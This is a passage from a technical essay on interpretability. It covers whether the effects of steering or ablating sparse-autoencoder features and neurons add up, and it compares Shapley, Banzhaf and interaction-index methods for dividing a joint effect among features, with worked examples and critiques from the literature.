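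The residual for single effects ranged from 0.22 in engineering to 0.92 in chemistry across 14 subjects with 100 questions each. Adding pairs made the predictions worse in five subjects, most of all in law, where the residual rose from 0.77 to 0.93. A correctly fitted model with more terms cannot do worse, so these increases come from fitting error.

The result matters for CorrSteer's pruning step, which keeps a feature if it helps when steered alone. The single effects in the table are main effects, fitted to predict these masks as well as possible. Adding up the effects of steering each feature alone could not predict them better, apart from fitting error, and might predict them much worse.

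#### Why steering might be less additive

The removal and steering experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show why their results differ. One possible cause is the strength of the interventions. Each steered feature was set to its average activation on correct answers, which is not extreme, but the 16 edits together may have pushed the model further than the removals did.

Spreading the features over many layers probably matters more. In the removal experiment, all 16 edits reach the later layers at the same point. In the steering experiment, the edit at layer 12 changes the activations that later edits, such as those at layers 14 and 15, are added to. How the later layers respond to an edit can depend on which earlier edits are on.

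The score is also much coarser. Suppose 16 features of similar strength have additive effects on a question's logits, and the answer becomes correct only if their total passes a threshold, which happens for 10% of masks. By the normal approximation, single effects would leave about 66% of the variance in that question's result unexplained, and adding pairs would reduce that to about 38%. These figures are close to the measured ones, even though the features in this calculation do not interact in the logits.

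Averaging over many questions would smooth out the thresholds if each feature pushed most questions in the same direction, but not if different questions responded to different features. Ma and colleagues' results look more like the second case, because the average residual was 0.63 for a single subject with 100 questions and about the same for all 1,400. The coarse score could therefore account for much of the steering residual. Repeating the experiment with the log-probability of the right answer as the score would test this.

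#### Combining steering directions elsewhere

A graded score did give an additive result in *PERSONA* (2026), which combines steering vectors for whole personality traits. The model's carelessness score was 2.8 without steering. The "inventive" vector raised it by 0.7 and the "nervous" vector by 7.7. With both vectors the score was 11.2, as an additive model predicts. This is only one pair of vectors at one strength, but it shows that steering effects can add up even when they are side effects.

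*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports that jointly suppressing the three Qwen features mentioned earlier produced sentences without content in 7 of 72 answers (just under 10%). None of the 360 answers from five comparison conditions showed this pattern, so the effect seems to be specific to these features rather than a general result of suppressing several directions.

Even when two interventions combine successfully, the result can depend on an interaction between them. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found groups of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that represent countries, and others that represent relations such as "capital" or "currency". They asked the model for the capital of China and replaced concepts by suppressing one group and amplifying another. Replacing China with Nigeria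 gave "Abuja", and replacing "capital" with "currency" gave "Yuan". Making both replacements gave "Naira", Nigeria's currency.

Across all combinations, replacing both worked 90% of the time, about what one would expect if the two replacements succeeded independently (96% for countries and 92% for relations). But the two replacements interact strongly if the score is the probability of "Naira". That probability was 34% with both replaced. "Naira" was not among the five most likely answers with either replacement alone, so its probability was at most 0.6% with only the country replaced and 5.4% with only the relation replaced. The interaction was therefore about 28 percentage points or more. The model has to combine a country with a relation to name a currency, and it could not do this by adding separate effects on that word.

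### Tests on other components and models

The largest interaction among these studies was in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) studied rows of MLP output weights, each of which writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. Removing one row raised the model's loss by 0.022, and removing another raised it by 0.006. Removing both raised it by 2.040, which is 2.012 more than the sum of the separate effects and over 70 times that sum.

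At half strength, the extra damage was only 0.053. The gradient-based formula for interactions predicts that doubling both strengths will quadruple the interaction, but here it grew 38-fold. The two rows apparently compensate for each other's loss until the model has lost nearly all of both.

Other pairs also interacted. Tzanakakis and colleagues fitted models to joint removals of ten rows and tested them on 20 other combinations. Adding pairwise terms to the models raised the held-out R² from 0.58 to 0.79 for full-strength removals and from 0.52 to 0.89 for half-strength removals.

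Interactions can have opposite signs within one layer. Tzanakakis and colleagues removed pairs of rows from a set of three in layer 7 of the small language model SmolLM2-1.7B and measured the percentage increase in loss.

| Rows removed | Sum of separate increases | Joint increase |
|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986 | 867 |
| 227 and 749 | 701 | 773 |
| 161 and 749 | 289 | 2 |

Removing row 161 alone raised the loss by 287%, but this damage disappeared when row 749 was also removed. Row 161 is therefore essential only when row 749 is present. Removing rows one at a time would not reveal this dependence and would make row 749 look unimportant. Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the measurement with separate code to rule out a programming error, but they do not propose a mechanism.

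These cases show how large interactions can become, but not how often large interactions occur. The researchers picked rows with exceptionally large activations, and several of the removals practically destroyed the model. Ma and colleagues' features are a better guide to ordinary SAE features because they include the most active features on each prompt.

#### A single-cell model

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied SAE features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of individual cells. A companion study had removed 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathways. For every pair, the joint effect on later features was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, with a median ratio of 0.74. Kendiukhov then removed eight sets of three features and found an average ratio of 0.59.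 Only seven of 5,000 effects on individual later features were larger than the sum.

Kendiukhov concludes that the model is highly redundant. Features from the same pathway may well overlap, but the ratio was just as low for the one set that mixed two pathways.

The unit of measurement could explain much of the pattern. Elsewhere in the paper, Kendiukhov measures effects as Cohen's d, an average change divided by a standard deviation. The combination tests may have used the same unit, with the standard deviation taken over the changes in individual cells. If so, combining two equal, additive effects that vary independently between cells would double the average change but multiply the standard deviation by √2. The ratio would then be 1/√2, or 0.71, without any redundancy, and for three features it would be 1/√3, or 0.58. Both are close to the reported ratios, so the results are weak evidence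 of interaction unless the raw changes show the same shortfall.

#### Neurons for refusal

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for interactions between MLP units, or neurons, that affect whether a model refuses a request. In each of four models, they removed each of the 105 pairs among the 15 most important neurons. They divided the size of each interaction by that of the pair's joint effect.

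In Qwen3-4B, the average was about 2% among pairs with a measurable effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 6% for neurons in the same layer and 26% for neurons in different layers. Results for the other two models were inconclusive because the effects of single neurons were smaller than the noise.

Neurons in the same layer have exactly additive effects on that layer's output, because removing one does not change the activity of the others. Liu and colleagues argue that their effects must therefore be additive overall, but later layers can still make them interact. Many of the same-layer pairs in Llama came from the model's last layer, where only the final normalisation can make their effects interact.

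They also tested whether small pairwise interactions accumulate. For each prompt, they added up the interactions and compared the total with what single-neuron effects did not explain. The correlation was 0.20 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.18 in Qwen3-4B, so they describe the interactions as noise. But the test used only 16 prompts, so a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. The evidence that interactions do not accumulate is therefore weaker than the evidence that individual interactions are small in Qwen3-4B.

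### How much comes from the dictionary

Some interactions between SAE features may come from how the SAE divides up an activation. Suppose the model represents a concept along one direction, and the concept's effect on the score levels off as the activation along that direction grows. If the SAE has one feature for the concept, this levelling off is part of that feature's solo effect. If an SAE trained on the same model instead splits the concept into two features that are usually active together, the levelling off appears as an interaction between them, and each feature is partly redundant.

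Absorption can have a similar result. An SAE might have a general feature for words that start with S and a specific one for "short". Because "short" always starts with S, the specific feature can take over the general one's contribution, and the general feature stays off on that word. Removing the general feature then has no effect there, and steering with it may add little because the specific feature already supplies the same information.

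Better reconstruction does not necessarily mean weaker interactions. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma-3 1B and found that, on prompts with a high additivity residual, the additive model tended to predict incorrectly whether a removal would help or hurt. The SAE's reconstruction error on a prompt did not predict these mistakes.

#### Other seeds and other kinds of SAE

If features depend on the details of SAE training, their interactions do too. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs with different random seeds on vision models and paired each feature with the most similar available one in another SAE. Li then removed each feature in a pair separately and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

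Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. At one layer, 41% passed with 6,144 features and 70% with half as many. Feature splitting does not seem to explain most of the failures, because replacing a feature with up to eight features from the other SAE passed hardly more often than replacing it with one.

Li removed features one at a time in vision models, so the numbers may not carry over to interactions in language models. But if removing a feature has no close equivalent in another SAE, a reported interaction between that feature and another may hold only in the SAE where researchers found it.

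The type of SAE also affects how many features appear to control a behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared three SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. They used a standard search for a small set of features that controls which country the model assigns to a city. The search selected 12,900 features in one SAE, 2,828 in another and 3,654 in the third. Dividing credit among the selected features would therefore give quite different shares for each SAE.

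Hoang and colleagues also removed the same feature in many contexts and found that few features changed the model's logits in one consistent direction. Features tied to facts had more regular effects than features used for copying or following rules given in the prompt. These findings are compatible with Ma and colleagues' low residuals, which they calculate separately for each prompt, because the effects of 16 features can be additive on every prompt and still differ greatly from one prompt to the next.

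#### Polynomial decoders

An SAE can also represent interactions explicitly. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual method of finding active features but add products of their activations to the reconstruction:

h ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + three-feature terms

Features i and j contribute the vector bᵢⱼ only when both are active. For example, a feature for stars and one for coffee can jointly represent Starbucks, which would otherwise need its own feature. To avoid storing a separate vector for each of millions of pairs, Koromilas and colleagues build all the vectors from a small shared set. This adds about 3% to the size of an SAE for GPT-2 small.

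Across four language models, the reconstruction was about as accurate as an ordinary SAE's. Single features became better at identifying properties such as a text's language or topic, with F1 scores (a standard accuracy measure) rising by about eight points on average. The strength of a learned pair term barely correlated with how often the two features occurred together (0.06), so the terms do more than record common combinations. A language model judged 8,550 of 70,000 pair terms (12%) highly interpretable.

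Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 small towards 27 combined concepts, and PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of them. The steering vector was dᵢ + dⱼ, without the pair term bᵢⱼ, so the test did not measure how the pair terms themselves affect the output. It does show that training with pair terms can improve the single-feature directions.

A polynomial decoder changes where an interaction appears but does not necessarily remove it. With an ordinary SAE, any interaction must arise in the later layers. With PolySAE, removing either of two features also removes their shared term zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ, so the two can interact even if the rest of the model is affine. In an ordinary SAE with a separate Starbucks feature, that feature alone would make the same contribution, much as the finished detector did in the compiled Tracr model.

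## Shapley values as a rule for dividing credit

Measuring how features interact does not determine how much of a joint gain to credit to each one. In the three-feature example, the solo effects do not sum to the full gain of 15 points, and neither do the removal effects or the main effects. In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members so that the shares always sum to the total. The rule now underlies SHAP, probably the most popular tool for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. SHAP usually divides a prediction among the model's inputs, such as a loan applicant's income and age. The same arithmetic works for internal features that an experimenter switches on and off.

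### Orders of arrival

Suppose the features arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in score when it arrives. The credit then depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages each feature's credit over all possible orders (six for three features).

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 6 | 0 |
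| C, A, B | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| **Average** | **7** | **4.5** | **3.5** |

Every row sums to 15, so the averages do too.

Some orders place the same features before A, and A's contribution is then the same. Grouping such orders together gives the usual formula for the share of feature i among n features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first factorial counts the orders in which the features in S can arrive before i, and the second counts the orders in which the rest can arrive after it. For A, the weight is 1/3 when neither B nor C is on, 1/6 when only B or only C is on, and 1/3 when both are on. A's share is 6/3 + 1/6 + 11/6 + 9/3 = 7.

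With two players, each player's Shapley value is the average of its solo effect and its removal effect. In Erramilli's experiment on GPT-2 small, removing the primary and backup name movers together lowered the score by 1.869 logits. The Shapley shares of that drop are 0.99 logits for the primaries and 0.88 for the backups. Each share is more than twice the drop from removing either group alone.

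### The axioms

Shapley justified the rule by showing that no other rule satisfies a short list of conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the gain of the full set.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount in every background get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing in any background gets zero.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each feature's share is the sum of its shares for those two.

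We can see why only one rule meets these conditions by taking the terms of the three-feature example one at a time. The term for A and B, treated as a score of its own, is −5 points when both are on and zero otherwise. C never affects this score, so its share is zero. A and B are interchangeable, so each gets −2.5. The same reasoning divides every other term equally among its members, and linearity allows us to add up the results.

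| Term | Size | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A and B | −5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| A and C | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **15** | **7** | **4.5** | **3.5** |

C's whole share comes from interactions.

Solo effects, removal effects and main effects all satisfy symmetry, dummy and linearity, but not efficiency. A researcher who doesn't need the credits to sum to the total therefore has no reason, based on these axioms, to prefer the Shapley value. Crediting features in one fixed order satisfies all four axioms except symmetry.

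### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, which originated as a measure of voting power, averages the same contributions as the Shapley value but gives every background the same weight. It therefore equals the main effect in a factorial experiment, which is 6.75 for A, 4.25 for B and 3.25 for C.

For an interaction among k features, each member gets 1/k of it under the Shapley value and 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ under the Banzhaf value. Both fractions are one half for a pair, so the rules differ only when interactions involve three or more features. In the example, each feature gets 1 point of the three-feature interaction under Shapley and 0.75 under Banzhaf. The remaining 0.75 points are not assigned to any feature, so the Banzhaf values sum to 14.25.

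The weights differ much more with 16 features. The Shapley value gives each size of background the same total weight, so a feature's solo effect and its removal effect each get a weight of 1/16. The Banzhaf value gives each of these effects a weight of 1/32,768 and puts 88% of the total weight on backgrounds with five to ten features on. In the earlier example where eight features feed an OR gate, each feature has a Banzhaf value of 1/128 but a Shapley value of 1/8.

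The Banzhaf value is easier to estimate than the Shapley value from random masks that switch on each feature with probability one half, because those masks sample backgrounds in the same proportions the Banzhaf value uses. They rarely sample the nearly empty and nearly full backgrounds, which the Shapley value weights heavily.

### Different behaviour, same shares

Because the Shapley value splits each interaction equally, features that work together in quite different ways can get identical shares.

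| | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Additive | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Both are needed (AND) | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |

Removing A from the full set reduces the effect by 0 points in the first row, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third, so a share of one half doesn't show which reduction to expect. Likewise, three additive features with effects of 7, 4.5 and 3.5 points would have the same Shapley values as A, B and C, but steering the third feature alone would add 3.5 points, while steering C alone adds nothing.

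In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) measure what a Shapley value leaves out about a feature's interactions. For each feature, they look for a second scoring rule in which switching on that feature changes the score by the feature's effect, and switching on any other feature leaves the score unchanged. Such a rule exists only if the feature has no interactions. Otherwise, they use least squares to find the rule whose changes come closest to meeting these conditions. Its value for the full set is the feature's Shapley value, and the mismatch is the feature's residual. In the three-feature example, the residuals of A, B and C are 35%, 31% and 52% as large as the features' own effects, measured by root mean square over all the runs, so C's share is the least reliable guide to what its feature does.

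One of their examples is a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For a light reading of 320 at hour 10, including the light level raised the expected prediction by 0.16 when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known. The average is −0.04, so light looks almost irrelevant even though it changes the prediction substantially in both cases.

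This kind of cancellation can also affect steering. If A and B each add 1 point alone but together add 0 points, both have a Shapley value of zero. The residuals would reveal the problem, but calculating them requires evaluating every mask, which limits the method to 20 to 30 features.

### The cost for model components

Computing exact Shapley values also requires all 2ⁿ masks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the computation is NP-hard in general. Researchers therefore estimate the values by sampling. A standard method switches the features on one at a time in a random order, records the change in score at each step, and averages each feature's changes over many orders. Each order gives one contribution per feature and needs n − 1 new runs, because all orders share the runs with all features off and all features on.

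The number of orders to sample depends on how much a feature's contribution varies between them. C's contributions in the six orders have a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If each of 16 features varied that much, reducing the standard error to half a point would take 53 orders, or about 800 masks. For 10,000 features, it would take about 530,000 masks, and an error of half a point would be far too large when thousands of features share a gain of 15 points. If interactions are sparse, it takes less compute to fit a model such as ProxySPEX's and convert its Fourier coefficients into Shapley values.

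Neuron Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2020, applies the rule to the filters of image classifiers. To reduce the number of runs, it mostly samples filters that could still be among the most important. Removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values practically destroyed the accuracy of the Inception-v3 network. This result confirms that the method found an important group of filters, but not that it divided the credit within the group correctly, since many other divisions would have put the same 30 filters at the top.

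### Do the axioms fit the purpose of an explanation?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that conditions suited to sharing winnings need not suit explanations. Among the axioms, they mainly criticise additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games. They argue that it makes sense for additive models but has little justification for others.

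Their example is a model that multiplies its inputs, which are independent and average zero. If any input is unknown, the expected product is zero, so all the inputs must be known to get a nonzero value, and Shapley values divide that value equally among them. With inputs of 1 and 10, each gets 5. But raising the first input by one unit would add 10 to the product, while raising the second by one unit would add only 1.

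In steering experiments, additivity is easier to defend. The score is usually an average over prompts, so under additivity a feature's share of the average gain equals the average of its shares on each prompt. Additivity does not ensure consistency across scales, so dividing a gain in accuracy can rank the features differently from dividing the same gain in log-odds.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that dividing credit into shares does not serve some of the purposes people want explanations for, such as finding out what to change. Suppose a model's output is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a Shapley value of +2. The output is already at its maximum, so raising x further would lower it, even though the positive value suggests that it would help.

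Another purpose of dividing credit is to pick out the cause that made the difference. In an example from the literature on explanation, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. The Shapley value gives two thirds of the credit to the temperature and one sixth to each mutation. Removal effects match people's preference, giving 1 to the temperature and 0 to each mutation.

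These examples are evidence against reading a Shapley value as the effect of a particular change, but not against using it to divide a total. Kumar and colleagues accept the method in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

#### Dropping symmetry

Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed a fix in 2019, which Kumar and colleagues discuss. When one input is known to cause another, their method averages only over orders in which the cause is added before the effect. The credits still add up to the total, but the method no longer satisfies symmetry.

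Features in a language model have a natural order of this kind, because earlier layers affect later ones. Suppose A is in an earlier layer than C, and B's position is left open. Averaging over the three orders with A before C gives shares of 4.3, 3.7 and 7 points for A, B and C. If C is in the earlier layer instead, the shares are 9.7, 5.3 and 0. C goes from the largest share to none because whichever of A and C comes later gets their whole interaction. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a serious limitation. Knowing the layers does not remove this limitation, because A coming first in the computation is no reason to credit C with their whole interaction.

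### Irrelevant inputs with high shares

A more radical objection began with Huang and Marques-Silva's *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which defines relevance using sufficient sets of inputs. A set is sufficient if fixing its inputs at their current values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would become insufficient if any of its inputs were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

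*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 if the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four inputs are 0, the output is 0. It would stay 0 if only the first input changed, so that input is irrelevant. Yet the first input has a Shapley value of 0.172, which is larger in absolute size than the −0.120 assigned to each of the others.

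SHAP leaves inputs out by letting them vary, so the value of a set is the model's average output when only the inputs in that set are fixed. Over all 16 possible combinations of inputs, the average is 3/16. Fixing the first input at 0 doubles it to 3/8, so SHAP credits that input with making an output of 1 more likely, even though the actual output is 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four inputs. In 61.7% of them, at least one prediction gave an irrelevant input a larger share than a relevant one, and in 1.9% an irrelevant input had the largest share for at least one prediction. Across all predictions, the rates were lower, at about 10% and 0.16%. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, then proved that functions with these problems exist for arbitrarily large numbers of inputs. These proofs don't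 establish how often the problems occur in trained models.

#### Which part is at fault

Defenders of Shapley values can dispute the definition of relevance, because the first input does affect what the model outputs on average, and a person may reasonably want to know that. Whether the share is misleading depends on whether the question is about the average or about what guarantees this particular output. The NeurIPS conference rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (the reviews are public), but *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

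The critics have since narrowed their claim. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, keep Shapley's rule and blame the choice of value function. They propose a function that equals 1 if a set of inputs guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this function, the first input in the example above gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) hold the same position in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) builds scores on both rules.

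Their repair is computationally demanding. Deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that no score consistent with relevance can therefore be easy to compute in general. For this reason, Marques-Silva and colleagues test sufficiency only on a sample of inputs.

For a graded score such as accuracy, the repair also needs a threshold. Suppose we count the three-feature experiment as a success if the gain is at least 10 points. A and C together reach this whether B is on or off, so they get half the credit each and B gets none. If success means at least 12 points, all three features are needed, so each gets a third.

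#### The same example with features

When features are steered on and off, "off" refers to an actual run, not an average over possible inputs. This removes part of the problem illustrated by a two-input example from *The Explanation Game*. The model outputs 1 whenever the first input is on. When the first input is off, the output is 1.5 if the second is on and −0.5 if the second is off. When both are on, the first input alone guarantees the output of 1, but SHAP's averages give it 0 credit and give the second input 0.25.

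The two inputs can also be treated as features, with gains measured from the run with both off. The first feature alone gains 1.5, the second alone gains 2, and both together gain 1.5. The Shapley values are 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. The first feature now gets some credit, but the second still ranks higher, although removing it from the full set changes nothing. This is a familiar disagreement between solo and removal effects, and any single ranking has to favour one of them.

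### Guessing how a model will behave

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, as efficiency requires. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if each input to a model without interactions gets the attribution it would have by itself. SHAP satisfies both conditions.

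"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" examines what happens when an input changes a little, such as whether raising it would raise the output. The paper proves that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no test of such questions based on attributions like Shapley values is guaranteed to beat guessing. Any gain in detecting real effects can come with an equal rise in false alarms.

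To illustrate the proof, suppose that steering a single feature at a strength of 10 gains 8 points over a strength of 0. Completeness then fixes the feature's attribution at 8. In one model, the gain may have risen steadily and still be rising at 10. In another, it may have peaked at 12 points at a strength of 6 and be falling. The attribution is 8 in both, so the researcher can't use it to decide whether to try a strength of 11. The gradient at 10 would show whether a small enough increase in strength would raise the gain.

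The theorem concerns the worst case, and results on real networks might be better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. In almost all experiments, SHAP was close to guessing, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at identifying which inputs the output was sensitive to. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but all methods were close to guessing on images.

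*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies that the theorem is unsurprising, since nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly nonlinear model. Its own theorem is even less favourable to attribution, because it shows failures for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It proposes attributing the output to groups of inputs instead of single ones. For features, this would mean reporting one number for A and C together, the measured gain of 11 points.

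Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct remedy: stating the question and running the model until it is answered. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 evaluations to test whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs with a guaranteed detection rate above 90%. But deciding whether to raise one feature's strength from 10 to 11 takes only one more run on each prompt.

The theorem requires inputs that can take many values, so it does not cover experiments in which features are only on or off. But the equal shares for OR and AND gates show that Shapley values can't predict the result of a particular on–off change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's outcome. An eligibility criterion is an on–off feature, and its Shapley value could also be near zero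 because it helps in some combinations and harms in others.

### Correlated inputs and redundant features

Much of the debate about SHAP concerns correlated inputs. When SHAP leaves out an input, it can replace it with values that are plausible given the remaining inputs, or with values drawn without regard to them. Kumar and colleagues describe this choice as a catch-22.

If the method replaces missing inputs with values that are plausible given the other inputs, an input that the model never uses can get credit because it predicts one that the model does use. If it draws the values independently, it tests the model on combinations that never occur. For example, if a third input is always the product of the first two, varying it alone produces impossible data. Other researchers exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real data but behave fairly on the artificial combinations,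 so that the explanations hide the discrimination.

The first half of this dilemma largely disappears when a researcher intervenes on internal features. The mask sets each feature directly, so a feature that only correlates with an effective one adds nothing in any background and gets zero credit. The second half remains because ablation can still produce activations that never occur normally, and the Shapley value weights these runs the same as any others with the same number of ablated features. The value function also depends on whether ablated features are replaced with zeros, average values or values from other prompts, so this choice can change the shares.

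Redundancy is also a problem for Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues show that duplicating an input changes the shares of all the others, even though the model's behaviour stays the same. Consider only features A and C from the running example. A alone gains 6 points, C alone gains 0, and both together gain 11, so their Shapley values are 8.5 and 2.5. If another SAE splits C into two features, either of which has C's full effect, A's share rises to 9.33. The two new features get 0.83 each, or 1.67 together, which is a third less than C received. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) treats a similar failure as violating an axiom that an explanation should stay consistent when two inputs become copies of each other. The shares of SAE features therefore depend on the dictionary, even when two dictionaries describe the same computation.

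### Interaction indices

Interaction indices assign credit to sets of features as well as single ones, which recovers some of the information about interactions that the shares leave out. The table shows three of these indices for the running example, for sets no larger than pairs.

| | Grabisch–Roubens | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 5.5 |
| B | 4.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| C | 3.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
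| A and B | −3.5 | −4 | −3.5 |
| A and C | 6.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Sum** | **19.5** | **15** | **15** |

The interaction index that Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published in 1999 keeps the Shapley values and averages each pair's interaction over the backgrounds, with weights like Shapley's. With three features these weights are equal, so the pair entries match the average changes from the factorial experiment. The Shapley values and pair entries together do not sum to the gain, because each feature's Shapley value already includes its share of the interactions.

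The entries of the Shapley–Taylor index, from 2020, do sum to the gain. When the index is computed only up to pairs, each single-feature entry is that feature's solo effect. Each pair's entry is the interaction between its two features with all others off, plus a share of any larger interaction that includes both. Each larger interaction is split equally among the pairs it contains, so here the three-feature interaction of 3 points adds 1 point to each of its three pairs.

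Faith-Shap sets its entries so that their sums predict every mask's score as closely as possible. The sums must match the scores of the empty and full sets exactly, and the error on each other mask is weighted according to the mask's size. In the example, Faith-Shap misses each of the six remaining masks by half a point. Shapley–Taylor matches the single-feature scores exactly and misses each pair by 1 point. Adding up the ordinary Shapley values misses by up to 4.5 points, since it predicts 11.5 for A and B together instead of 7.

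All three indices show that A and B overlap while A and C support each other. They also distinguish OR gates, which have a pair entry of −1, from AND gates, which have a pair entry of +1. But they give C by itself different values (3.5, 0 and −0.5), so a claim about C alone still depends on the choice of index.

If the entries stop at pairs, a reader also can't see where the three-feature interaction went. Adding a three-feature entry solves this when there are only three features, but the lower-order entries can then mislead. As Kumar and colleagues point out in *Shapley Residuals*, the lower-order Shapley–Taylor entries describe only the interactions that occur when no other features are on. At order three, the entry for B and C is 0, although the two have an interaction of 3 points when A is on. That interaction appears only in the three-feature entry.

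Sixteen features have 16 Shapley values, but 136 entries when pairs are included and 696 when triples are added. Calculating the entries exactly still takes all 65,536 masks, and estimating them from fewer requires the same assumptions about sparse or low-order interactions as fitting interactions directly.

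## Whether a joint effect has shares, and what can be claimed instead

A rule such as Shapley's can divide any joint gain into shares, even the gain from an AND gate. Geneticists have long asked whether such shares describe anything real, because they wanted to know how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), Richard Lewontin argued that the question of how much is due to each cause has no answer when the causes interact.

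### Lewontin's wall

If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thinks it would be absurd to compare their contributions by volume of mortar and volume of brick. For the same reason, he rejects dividing a person's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment.

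Additive features are like the two bricklayers. In the three-feature example, A and C are partly like the other pair. Of the 11 points they gain together, 5 need both features. No experiment could show how many of those 5 belong to A, so splitting them equally is a convention.

Geneticists had tried to avoid this problem by calculating how much of the variation in height across a population was associated with differences in genes, rather than dividing one person's height between genes and environment. The analysis of a factorial experiment does the same for features. Lewontin objects that the result describes only one population. It can change when the mix of genotypes or environments changes, even if genes and environments affect height as before.

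Masks raise the same problem, because A's average effect depends on how often B and C are on. The average is 6.75 points when B and C are each on in half of the runs. If B is on in 90% of runs and C in 10%, independently of each other, it is 2.3 points. With those percentages swapped, it is 10.3. *Diversity and its causes*, a later assessment of Lewontin's work, asks which distribution should be standard: a uniform mix, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history produced. For features, the historical mix would be the combinations that occur on real text.

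A factor's share of the variance is also a poor guide to how the variance would change if that factor were held fixed. C contributes to the variance of 22.2 in the gains across the eight runs. Keeping C off lowers the variance to 7.7, but keeping C on raises it to 31.5, because A has larger effects when C is on.

Lewontin makes an exception for additive causes, but warns against inferring additivity from an experiment that found little interaction, since the experiment may have covered only a narrow range of conditions, as weak steering does. Lewontin recommends studying the "norm of reaction", a table of the trait for every combination of genotype and environment. The equivalent for features is the table of gains v(S).

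### Effects without shares

The philosopher Elliott Sober took up the problem in 1988 and concluded that different sciences apportion responsibility in different ways. Gravity and electricity each add their own acceleration to a particle, so physicists can separate them. Biologists can't do this for the genes and environment of one plant, but they can compare how much each matters across a population. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, replies that a single definition covers both sciences. In the notation of a later paper, *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott, 2008), it is

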